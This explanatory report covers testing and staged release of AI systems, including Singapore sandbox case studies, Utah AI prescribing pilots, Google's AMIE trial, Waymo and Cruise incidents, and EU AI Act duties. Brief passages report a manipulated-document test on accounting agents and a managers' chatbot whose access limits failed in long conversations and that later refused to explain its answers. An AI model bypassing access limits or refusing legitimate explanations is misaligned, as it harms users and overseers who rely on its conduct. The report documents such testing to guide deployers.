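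Fourteen of the projects used a language model to judge the answers, since people can't grade thousands of them. The foundation recommends this only with careful instructions and regular comparison with human experts. It also advises testers to choose risks that matter in the particular setting, expect to make their own test data, and inspect the steps inside an application as well as its final output.

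The pilot is good evidence about how organisations test applications and what obstacles they face. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so it can't show how often the applications failed.

### A hospital's report summariser, fact by fact

Changi General Hospital's project shows why testers should look at the intermediate steps. The hospital had built an application that reads colonoscopy (bowel examination) reports and laboratory reports on the tissue. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends follow-up according to an American guideline. The hospital wanted to use it on a large scale without a person checking every summary. It already had an automatic score for their quality but wasn't sure the score was reliable.

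According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the testing firm SoftServe used about 100 anonymised past reports with correct answers supplied by medical experts. It compared the application's eight facts and, separately, its recommendations with the experts' answers. It also designed checks for contradictions, such as reporting no adenomas (a type of polyp) but giving a size for the largest one. Finally, SoftServe wrote the guideline as fixed rules in ordinary software and ran the application's own facts through them to check whether its recommendation followed from those facts.

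Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong. Suppose a simplified guideline recommends follow-up after three years for patients who had five or more polyps, or any polyp of at least 10 mm. The application counts four polyps instead of six but correctly records that one measured 12 mm, so it still recommends three years. A test that checks only the recommendation would count this as a success. If the next patient has six polyps, all smaller than 10 mm, the same miscount would produce the wrong follow-up date.

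The separate checks also help developers find the fault. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the application is misapplying the guideline. If a fact is wrong, the developers can change how the application extracts it. SoftServe's experience suggested that extracting one fact at a time was more accurate than extracting all eight at once. Even if each fact is right 98% of the time, all eight are right in only 85% of reports, assuming the errors are independent.

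The rules also had gaps, because SoftServe had not programmed some unusual cases. It did not check the experts' answers against the guideline either. The work took about 30 hours, and the accuracy scores are confidential. The case study suggests that about 1,000 checked examples may be needed to measure accuracy in real use. Until the hospital has those examples, it could have the application quote the sentence from which it took each fact, as the case study also suggests. A doctor could then compare "8 mm" with the original sentence in seconds, without rereading the whole report.

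### From the pilot to a permanent sandbox

Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study, but they do not give an application regulatory approval (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, which may help buyers who can't judge a tester's competence.

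Some newer studies cover agents. In AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting*, the firm Knovel Engineering gave an accounting system about 100 invoices, receipts and bank statements, some of them blurred, tilted or compressed to resemble phone photos. Because the agents retain past transactions, the firm also tested whether a manipulated document could affect how the system handled later ones. The study describes the system as reliable under these conditions but publishes no error rates, so its test method is more useful to a buyer than its conclusion.

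Knovel tested a chatbot for managers at the property group City Developments. In this application, a supervising agent checks what the user may see and passes the question to an agent for finance, hotels or another part of the business. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* reports that rewording a question could change the answer. The average time left on one property's leases was 0.02 years in one reply and 0.0177 in another. The study treats this as more than a rounding difference, although 0.0177 rounds to 0.02. Some replies failed more clearly, giving the value as "unknown" when the company's data contained it. Access limits that held against direct questions sometimes failed in longer conversations, which a tester who asked each question in a fresh session would have missed.

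City Developments fixed these problems, and Knovel ran its tests again. The figures were now consistent and the access limits held, but the chatbot had begun refusing to explain how it reached its answers, something it had done properly before. Knovel found this only because it also repeated tests that the chatbot had already passed. The two rounds took about 240 hours of Knovel's time, including work on the fixes, and City Developments' staff spent about 50 hours preparing. An organisation that budgets for only one round of tests will have no money left to check whether its fixes have caused new problems.

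## Releasing in stages and monitoring afterwards

A system can pass every test and still fail in a way nobody thought to test, so organisations usually release it in stages. They first let the system do a little real work under close supervision, then relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. Before each stage, they should write down what counts as success, who decides whether to continue, and what would stop the release. Managers who settle these things afterwards will be tempted to explain away failures.

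| Stage | What to measure | Who decides to go on | What stops or reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised use: a person approves every output before it takes effect | How many outputs reviewers change, and how much harm the errors would have done | The manager who answers for the service, after hearing the reviewers | One error that could have caused grave harm, or more corrections than the agreed limit |
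| Limited use with later review: the system acts, and a person checks every case soon afterwards | Errors that reached someone, how long they went unnoticed, and whether staff could undo them | The same manager, with a reviewer who has no stake in the project | Harm that staff could not undo, or a backlog of unchecked cases. Staff go back to approving every output |
| Sampled review: a person checks some of the cases | Error rate in a random sample, plus complaints, overrides and near misses | A manager or committee with the power to refuse | An error rate above the limit, or a sudden change in any measure. Staff check every case again |
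| Wider use: more sites, users or tasks | The same measures, separately for each new site or task | The management of each new site | Worse results at a site. That site stops, and the others look for the same fault |

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains, the system uses pictures of the patient's face and structured medical information to choose from a list of approved treatments, and it can't prescribe anything else. It offers adults only products that go on the skin and doesn't cover severe acne.

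The pilot described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) has three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. In the second stage, a wrong prescription can therefore reach a patient before any physician has seen it, though a physician will probably review it within a day or so. In the last stage, a wrong prescription that isn't in the sample may never be noticed unless the patient complains.

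Suppose the physicians approve all of the first 100 prescriptions. By the rule of three, this would support the claim that they would reject less than about 3% of the system's prescriptions. If the system then treated 10,000 people, up to 300 of them could get a prescription that a physician would have rejected. If the physicians instead approved all of the first 500 prescriptions, that number would fall to 60.

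It would also be slightly suspicious if the physicians objected to none of the first 100 prescriptions. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the rate in Utah is 96%, the physicians should object to about four of the 100, and the chance that they object to none is less than 2%. The Utah patients might have easier skin problems, but the physicians might also be approving prescriptions without looking closely. The state could check how closely they look by planting a few wrong prescriptions among those awaiting approval.

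Even careful approval is limited evidence. A physician who sees the same photograph as the system may miss the same thing, and can't know when approving a cream whether it will irritate the skin three weeks later. Patients may also learn to change their answers until the app gives them what they want. Not all the reviewers are independent, since Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the physician team that oversees the pilot. An outside check would help, and Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is bringing in outside evaluators.

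### The missing pass marks

Utah had already started a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot has run since January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The published contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has the same three stages with larger numbers. Physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review them afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check 5–10% each month.

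The contract lists sensible measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI in the first stage and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician in the second. But it sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter about the pilot, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, but it doesn't give a number either.

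A pass mark can be simple. For the acne pilot, Utah could allow at most eight disagreements in the first 100 prescriptions, and none that could have led to serious harm. If physicians agree with the system 96% of the time in the long run, it has a 98% chance of staying within the limit of eight. If they agree only 88% of the time, the chance is 14%. The serious-harm condition matters because a trivial difference of opinion and a dangerous mistake lower the agreement rate equally. The state says reviewers in the Doctronic pilot analyse each disagreement and score its risk.

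The number of patients should also depend on how varied the work is. Doctronic's list has 192 entries, from vitamins to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If each of the first 250 patients renews one drug, each drug averages 1.3 patients, and physicians may not see the AI renew some of the riskiest drugs before the second stage. The state could release the drugs in groups, with the blood thinners last. Nolla's list of skin treatments is short, so 100 patients are a much better test, and mistakes with those treatments are usually less dangerous.

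Reviewing a random sample finds rare errors slowly. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and one each month is wrong. A 10% sample has a 10% chance of including that month's error, so it takes about seven months to have a better than even chance of catching one. With a 5% sample it takes about 14 months, longer than the pilot. Reviewers can find errors sooner by also reading every case in which a patient complained or a pharmacist queried the renewal. They should count those cases separately, because only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

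It is clearer who can end Doctronic's contract than what would lead them to do so. Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end it at any time and for any reason. Doctronic must send monthly reports, including complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can't start a pilot unless the agency that regulates the profession agrees. This is a useful check, because the office has a mandate to foster innovation as well as to protect the public.

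### A physician watching every conversation

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Before their urgent care appointments, 100 patients chatted with AMIE while a physician watched on a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

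1. There was immediate concern that someone would come to harm.
2. The conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
3. The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in what AMIE or the patient wrote.
4. The patient asked to stop.

The researchers began with ten patients and then paused recruitment, as planned, to read all the transcripts and check that the supervision worked. They changed nothing and continued. No physician had to stop a conversation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the clinic's final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and AMIE's first choice was right for 55.

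Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. They also spoke to the patient about something in the conversation on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The first two are more worrying for unsupervised use. If two in 100 conversations need that kind of clarification, a clinic using AMIE unsupervised for 5,000 conversations a year would have about 100 patients who didn't get it. With so few cases, the true number could be several times higher or lower.

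The study also had an easier group of patients than a clinic would. It excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone staff had judged to need emergency care, and patients had to use a computer rather than a phone. Even so, two patients wanted to discuss a problem that should have excluded them, which emerged only during the chat because they had given a different reason for the appointment. A clinic that releases such a chatbot for "simple" complaints should expect some patients to bring other ones.

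AMIE's supervisors decided in seconds whether to intervene, so their stop criteria had to be visible on a screen. A manager deciding whether to move to the next stage needs different criteria, such as the number of corrections per 100 conversations. The study's design would suit a first stage, but its results don't justify skipping a second, in which physicians would read each transcript before the appointment instead of watching live. Physicians would need time set aside for this, because clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient.

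### Stages for machines that move

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, call for staged physical validation because a collision can't be undone, whereas a physician can withdraw a prescription before the patient collects it. The later stages have to provide evidence about long unattended use, rare hazards and different equipment, which a controlled experiment usually can't provide.

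Two of their scales suggest an order for the stages. The first, authority, runs from recommending an action, through taking reversible actions that a person approves, to acting directly. The second, how closely the system is tied to its surroundings, runs from a simulation that testers can reset to shared spaces where effects are hard to reverse. The stages for the hospital delivery robot might look like this.

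| Stage | What the robot may do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose routes, which staff compare with their own | Simulation and recorded trips |
| 2 | Carry linen at walking pace, with a handler beside it | One corridor, outside visiting hours |
| 3 | Carry linen alone, with a handler on call | The same corridor, all day |
| 4 | Carry samples that staff could replace | The same corridor, then a second route |
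| 5 | Carry samples that staff could not easily replace | Only routes with a good record in stage 4 |

From stage 3 onwards, the hospital should make changes to the load, the hours or the route one at a time. If a robot carrying samples switches to night hours and a new route together, and deliveries begin to fail, nobody will know which change caused the failures.

Zhu and Cai propose widening a system's permissions only where evidence supports five things: a record of where each action came from, limits on authority, detection of failures, safe recovery, and human control suited to the task. They call this "justified delegation" and present it as a rule of thumb, not a proven law. These criteria cover more than a count of clean trips, which gives the hospital almost no evidence about recovery. The hospital can get that evidence by injecting faults at stage 2, while the handler is still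 there.

### What to record after release

Once people stop checking every case, the organisation depends on its records to reveal problems. The delivery robot's records could include the following.

| Record | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The robot brakes within 30 cm of a person | The sensor that fails to see people also fails to record the near miss |
| Intervention | A porter frees, steers or restarts the robot | Busy staff help the robot and don't write it down |
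| Override | A nurse cancels the robot's delivery and sends a porter | Overrides fall when the robot improves, but also when staff stop checking |
| Complaint | A visitor reports that the robot blocked a wheelchair | Many people don't know where to complain |
| Exposure | Trips made, by hour and route | Without it, nobody can turn the other counts into rates |
| Version | Software, settings and map in use on each trip | Without it, nobody can connect a problem to an update |

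Software should fill in as much of this as possible, because staff under-report, as the health workers in Kano did.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in performance after release. It can happen even if nobody has touched the system, because patients, equipment or working habits have changed. Outcomes are the best evidence of drift, but they often arrive late. A clinic may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Staff can get earlier signs by watching what goes into the system, such as the share of photographs too dark to use, and what comes out, such as the share of patients who get each treatment. A change in either is a reason for staff to go back to checking cases by hand, but it doesn't prove that the system has become worse. When sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic, for example, the patients had changed too.

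Staff also need a rule for telling drift from chance. Suppose the robot makes 350 trips a week and someone has to intervene in 2% of them, or seven a week on average. Even if nothing changes, some weeks will have ten or eleven interventions. If the hospital investigates whenever there are 15 or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm less than once in three years. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the hospital has a 43% chance of noticing each week, so noticing will take two or three weeks on average. If it investigates at 12 or more instead, the chance of noticing rises to 74% a week, but there will be a false alarm every four or five months. A hospital with an engineer on site may well prefer the lower threshold.

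These limits suit frequent, minor events. If the robot knocks a patient over, the hospital should stop it and investigate at once, even if its average performance is good.

### Why an update can void earlier evidence

Zhu and Cai treat the prompts, tools and permissions around a model as part of the system under test, so a change to any of them can invalidate earlier test results. They cite research in which changing a coding agent's interface materially changed its performance.

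A small change can therefore matter a lot. A developer who adds "keep replies short" to a medical chatbot's prompt may remove the sentence that tells patients when to go to an emergency department. A new map may send a delivery robot past a children's ward for the first time. In the AMIE study, the researchers switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations because the first one had become too slow. They expected the change to make little difference, and they may have been right. But if the two models are counted separately, each has only about 50 conversations without a stop, which supports a stop rate below 6% rather than below 3%.

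The same problem could arise in Utah. If Nolla replaced its model after the 100th patient, the physicians' approvals would be evidence about the old model, and the new one would prescribe unsupervised from the start. The company's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign changes to the approved proposal. Whether a new model counts as a change depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old one.

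Repeating every stage after every update would be safest but would discourage developers from fixing faults. A regression test is an easier first check. The organisation keeps a library of cases, including ordinary ones and every failure and near miss so far, and runs the old and new versions on all of them. It then compares the results case by case, because totals can hide new faults. For example, the old version might handle 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one 960, having fixed 30 cases and broken 20. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so the apparent improvement may be luck. If one of the 20 broken cases is a missed emergency, the organisation should reject the update even if the improvement is real.

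Developers who see the library will tend to fix exactly those cases, so the deployer should keep some cases private and add new ones every month. If a model's output varies between runs, each case should be tested several times. If the new version passes, it can process live cases alongside the old one without its output being used, and then handle perhaps 1% of real cases before it takes over. The system should also go back at least one stage after a change to the model or to anything that affects safety.

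Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one causes trouble. It works only if the old version still exists and can read the current data, and if someone on duty is allowed to switch back without waiting for a meeting. The hospital should rehearse it. A buyer of a cloud service also has to make sure the developer won't withdraw the old model on the day the new one arrives.

Rolling back the software doesn't undo what it has already done. If a faulty version of a prescribing system ran for three days, someone must find every patient it prescribed for and contact those with wrong prescriptions. Finding the patients takes an hour if each prescription carries a version number, and perhaps weeks if it doesn't.

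### Driverless cars and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. From the first week of classes in August 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations (Education Week, 2026). The school district said that in one case a student was still crossing the road (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses*, 2025). Nobody reported an injury.

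The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a media report of a similar incident in Atlanta on 22 September. On 5 November Waymo sent the Austin district a letter with assurances about its software updates. By then the district had recorded 14 violations, and it soon counted five more, according to figures in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In December Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 cars. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the cars had already received the new software between 5 and 17 November, so the recall seems mainly to have documented an earlier repair.

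Waymo said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district had confirmed 24 violations by 20 January 2026. That makes ten since Waymo's letter, in a period that included the Christmas holidays. Some of the ten may have involved cars without the update, and Waymo may have been driving more miles. Nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate without a count of the buses that the cars did stop for. Still, there is little sign that the update solved the problem.

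One incident shows why a software update might not have been enough. On 12 January an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the US government's transport accident investigator, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

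Waymo had tested its software on school buses with the Austin district in December. A test of whether the car recognises a bus would have missed this failure, because the car did stop and a remote assistant then told it to proceed. The regression test therefore has to include the remote assistant. A safer rule would keep the car stationary until the stop arms fold away or two assistants agree that it can go, though the car would sometimes wait needlessly behind parked buses.

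Monitoring did catch the problem, but in Austin the evidence came from the school district's cameras. More than three months passed between the first recorded violations and the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May. A deployer should look for records that other people already keep, such as a hospital's security footage or a pharmacist's queries, because the system's own logs may contain the system's mistakes. For example, a car that doesn't register that a bus has its stop arms out won't log a violation.

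Cruise, a driverless car company owned by General Motors, lost its permission to operate in California much faster. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change what they did after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

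Pulling over after a collision is a reasonable fallback in most crashes, but it caused serious harm in one that the designers had not allowed for. Although the car's cameras recorded what happened, the department said that the footage Cruise first presented left out the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Good logs are of little use to a regulator who doesn't see them. The department based the suspension partly on its view that Cruise had misrepresented its cars' safety.

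### Is a staged release an experiment on the public?

One objection to staged release is that it uses patients and passers-by to find faults the developer should have found first. This objection has had support in Utah, where 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 urging the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials said physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

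That is a good answer for the first stage, but not for the second, when renewals go out before a physician has seen them. The state should therefore reconsider the board's objection at that point, using the first stage's results. Officials have invited the board to look at how often physicians agreed with the AI, though the board can only advise.

Consent partly answers the objection. AMIE's patients signed a consent form, and an ethics committee approved the study. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and where to complain, and users can ask for a physician at any time. Consent is weaker when people have no good alternative. Nolla's chief executive says the app can help people who would otherwise go without care, and those people are the least free to refuse it. Children who cross the road in front of a school bus have not consented, and asking them would be impractical.

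People who can't consent have to rely more on limits on harm. A cap of 100 patients and a list of mild treatments keep the possible damage in Nolla's first stage small. Nolla's contract also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its AI's output causes. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. It repeated the request in January for school days, after the violations had continued.

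Waymo's defenders can reply that human drivers already pose greater risks. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. If Waymo's cars had stayed away during school hours, some of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses.

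This is a strong argument against banning the cars, but a weaker one against restricting them for a few weeks while the company fixes a known fault. A good overall record doesn't show that the cars are better than people at this particular task, and every car running the same software can make the same mistake. A fair comparison would set the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally against the share for human drivers on the same roads. The bus cameras could supply much of the data for both. Until someone made that comparison, the district's proposal would have reduced Waymo's service by about eight hours each school day and removed the risk to the children whom the fault endangered most.

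## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

When several organisations contribute to one AI system, the one with the information often lacks the power to act. The Austin school district's cameras supplied the evidence of the fault in Waymo's cars, but the district hadn't bought or approved the cars and didn't run them. It could only ask Waymo to keep them away during school hours.

### How everyone can assume that someone else has checked

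Suppose a delivery robot drives into a glass door on a hospital ward. The developer of its vision model had tested the model on a standard set of images and expected the robot's maker to test it in buildings. The maker had tested the robot in its own warehouse, and its manual restricts the robot to "suitable indoor environments". The integrator, a contractor who connects a product to a site's other equipment, had confirmed that the robot could call the lift. The hospital had seen a safety certificate, and the regulator had checked that the maker's paperwork covered the usual hazards. All five had done their work honestly, but none of them had tested the robot in front of that door.

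Epic said its first sepsis model needed validation and tuning before deployment. A hospital could reasonably expect a published accuracy figure to indicate how well the model would work on its own wards, but Epic couldn't know how ill each hospital's patients were.

MLex points out that responsibility is even harder to assign when software updates keep changing a robot. If the maker updates the vision model in March and the hospital installs a glass door in April, each change may be harmless alone, and each organisation may be unaware of the other's.

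A sensible division gives each decision to the organisation that can know most about it.

| Organisation | What it can know | What it can't easily know | What it should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and its failures in tests | Which products and buildings will use the model | Whether a version is fit to supply, and which limits to disclose |
| Product maker | How the whole product behaves, and faults at all its customers | One customer's patients, staff and doors | The approved conditions of use, and when to warn customers or recall the product |
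| Integrator | Whether the product works with the lifts, network and records | How staff will use it a year later | Whether the connections are ready |
| Deployer | Its own cases, building, staff and near misses | Causes inside the model, and accidents elsewhere | Whether, where and how to use the system, and when to stop |
| Regulator | Patterns across companies, and confidential incident reports | Daily conditions at each site | The minimum for everyone, and whether to take a product off the market |

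Only the deployer sees its whole operating environment, so it should make the final decision to use a system there. But that decision doesn't make the deployer responsible for a fault it could not have found. If a system stops without explanation once a year at each of 200 hospitals, no hospital will consider its one stop significant, but the maker will see all 200 and must warn the hospitals.

To look for gaps, a hospital can use the list of conditions it drew up earlier and write next to each one which organisation tested it, when, and with which software version. In the imagined case, the row for glass doors would have been empty.

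### Who decides inside the hospital

Every system needs a named owner who is responsible for its use as well as its purchase. For a delivery robot this might be the head of nursing, because the IT department won't see when a blood sample arrives late. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

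Someone outside the team that wants the product should decide on its release, because a team that has spent months on a robot can easily dismiss a bad week as bad luck. A small clinic could ask a manager from another department, or swap reviewers with a neighbouring clinic. The reviewer must also have the power to refuse release. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that governance often produces a report or a dashboard but doesn't control whether a system goes into use. The paper doesn't measure how common this is. A hospital can easily prevent it by withholding the system's access to live records until the reviewer signs off.

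Many more people should be able to stop the system than to start it. Any nurse on shift should be able to stop the robot, but only the person who approved its release should be able to restart it after a serious fault. Staff who dislike the robot might stop it needlessly, so the hospital should record the reason for each stop and review the pattern every month. A needless stop delays some portering, but that is better than risking an injury.

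The hospital also needs a written record of each risk it has accepted. An entry might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | The robot delivers some blood samples too late to use |
| Evidence | 8 late deliveries in 400 daytime trips with version 4.2, so about 2%, and possibly up to 3.6% |
| Not tested | Nights, and days when a lift is out of service |
| Who bears the risk | Patients on two wards, who may need a second blood test |
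| Reason for accepting it | Porters deliver 5% late |
| Safeguard | An alarm calls a porter after ten minutes without progress |
| Accepted by | Director of nursing, 2 April |
| Expires | 2 October, or at the next software update |

The expiry date matters because people rarely revisit a decision without one. The row for untested conditions prevents a later manager from assuming that the approval covers use at night.

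A named owner can also become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they had little control over. To avoid this, the hospital must give the owner time and money for testing, and the right to refuse an update.

### Terms to agree before signing

The hospital can exercise that right only if its contract allows it. It should negotiate this term before signing, while the seller still has a reason to agree.

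| Term | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|
| Acceptance test on the buyer's cases | Who draws the cases, what counts as success, how many failures the buyer will allow, and how much it pays only after a pass |
| Known limits | A list of known failures, which the seller updates when other customers find new ones |
| Access to logs | The buyer can export the original records, including software versions and any remote help, and keep them after the contract ends |
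| Notice of updates | For example, 30 days' notice of any change to the model, prompts, maps or tools, with an exception for urgent security repairs |
| Right to roll back | The previous version stays available for, say, 90 days |
| Warning of incidents | How soon the seller must tell all customers about a serious fault at one of them |
| Exit | The buyer can cancel without penalty if the system falls below an agreed level |

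The pass mark for an acceptance test should allow for chance. Suppose the seller promises that the robot completes 95% of deliveries unaided, and the parties agree on 200 trips. If the test allows ten failures, which is 5% of 200, a robot that exactly meets the promise would still fail about 42% of the time. If the test allows 15 failures, that robot would pass about 96% of the time, while a robot that completes only 90% of deliveries would pass about 14% of the time. A seller will accept the higher limit more readily, and the buyer will still reject most robots that fall well short of the promise.

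Sellers have fair objections to some of these terms. A company with 300 customers can't maintain 300 versions of its software, and an old version may have a security hole. A workable compromise is to support the current version and the previous one, and to fix security holes in both. The product maker also depends on its suppliers. It can't promise the hospital 30 days' notice of a change if the model developer gives it only two weeks.

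A single clinic may have too little bargaining power to get any of these terms. It could buy through a group of hospitals, or at least ask for the acceptance test and the right to cancel, which protect it even if the seller refuses the other terms.

### Weapons scanners in American schools

Evolv Technologies sold its Express scanner as a high-tech alternative to metal detectors, and more than 800 American schools installed it. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of falsely advertising that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70%.

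In October 2022 one of the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people screened set off a false alarm, staff at a school with 1,000 students would have to check 500 of them every morning. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take more than four hours of staff time, leaving little of the promised saving.

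In 2023, Evolv added a setting meant to catch more knives. It told customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase, and that they might need more staff. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they lower the threshold for a sepsis alert. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said this made the system more like a cheaper metal detector.

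Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the BBC, whose own investigations had already contradicted the company's claims. The proposed order bans unsupported claims about the scanners, including claims about test results. It also lets certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. GovTech reported that Baltimore's schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating. That contract falls outside the cancellation period, so the city would need its own exit clause.

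*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first charge as concerning claims that were both false and unsubstantiated. The distinction between "false" and "unsubstantiated" helps buyers, because American sellers need a reasonable basis for such a claim when they make it. A school can ask to see the evidence for a claim before it signs.

The FTC's case was about advertising, though. The agency didn't set a minimum detection rate, and it acted two years after the stabbing. A school could have tested the claim that the scanner detects all weapons in an afternoon, by having staff carry 60 banned items through it among ordinary bags. One missed knife would have disproved the claim. Even if the scanner had caught all 60, a miss rate of up to 5% for items like those would still have been plausible by the rule of three.

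Some schools in Utah had problems with their AI weapons scanners, while others valued them as a deterrent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Even a scanner that misses some weapons may well discourage students from bringing them. A metal detector may do the same, so a school should compare the two before paying more for AI.

### Which public rules are binding

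Public rules on AI range from laws that carry fines to advice that organisations can ignore.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US law on deceptive claims | Binding | Sellers need evidence for what they claim |
| US medical device reporting | Binding | Makers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and faults |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but the duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Tests before sale, oversight and monitoring in use |
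| US guidance on AI medical devices | Guidance | How to plan updates and track performance |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Measurement in conditions similar to those of use |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Limits, tests and accountability suited to the agent |

Guidance can become binding by contract. If a hospital makes a voluntary standard a condition of payment, the seller has to meet it.

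### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and in August 2027 for safety-related AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

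| Type of system | Duties start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses that the Act lists | 2 December 2027 | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Safety-related AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Sepsis software, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Safety-related AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028, through separate machinery rules | A delivery robot's collision avoidance, if the robot needs outside assessment |

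A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore still be using, in 2031, sepsis software that never had to meet the high-risk rules.

The Act calls the organisation that sells a system under its own name the "provider", which is usually the product maker. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must test a high-risk system before sale, against measures and probability thresholds that it chooses in advance. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, and consider the likely context of use and the training it can expect users to have. Article 10 adds that the provider's data must take account of where and in what setting people will use the system. Article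 9 makes testing in real-world conditions optional, so a provider can meet all these requirements without visiting a customer.

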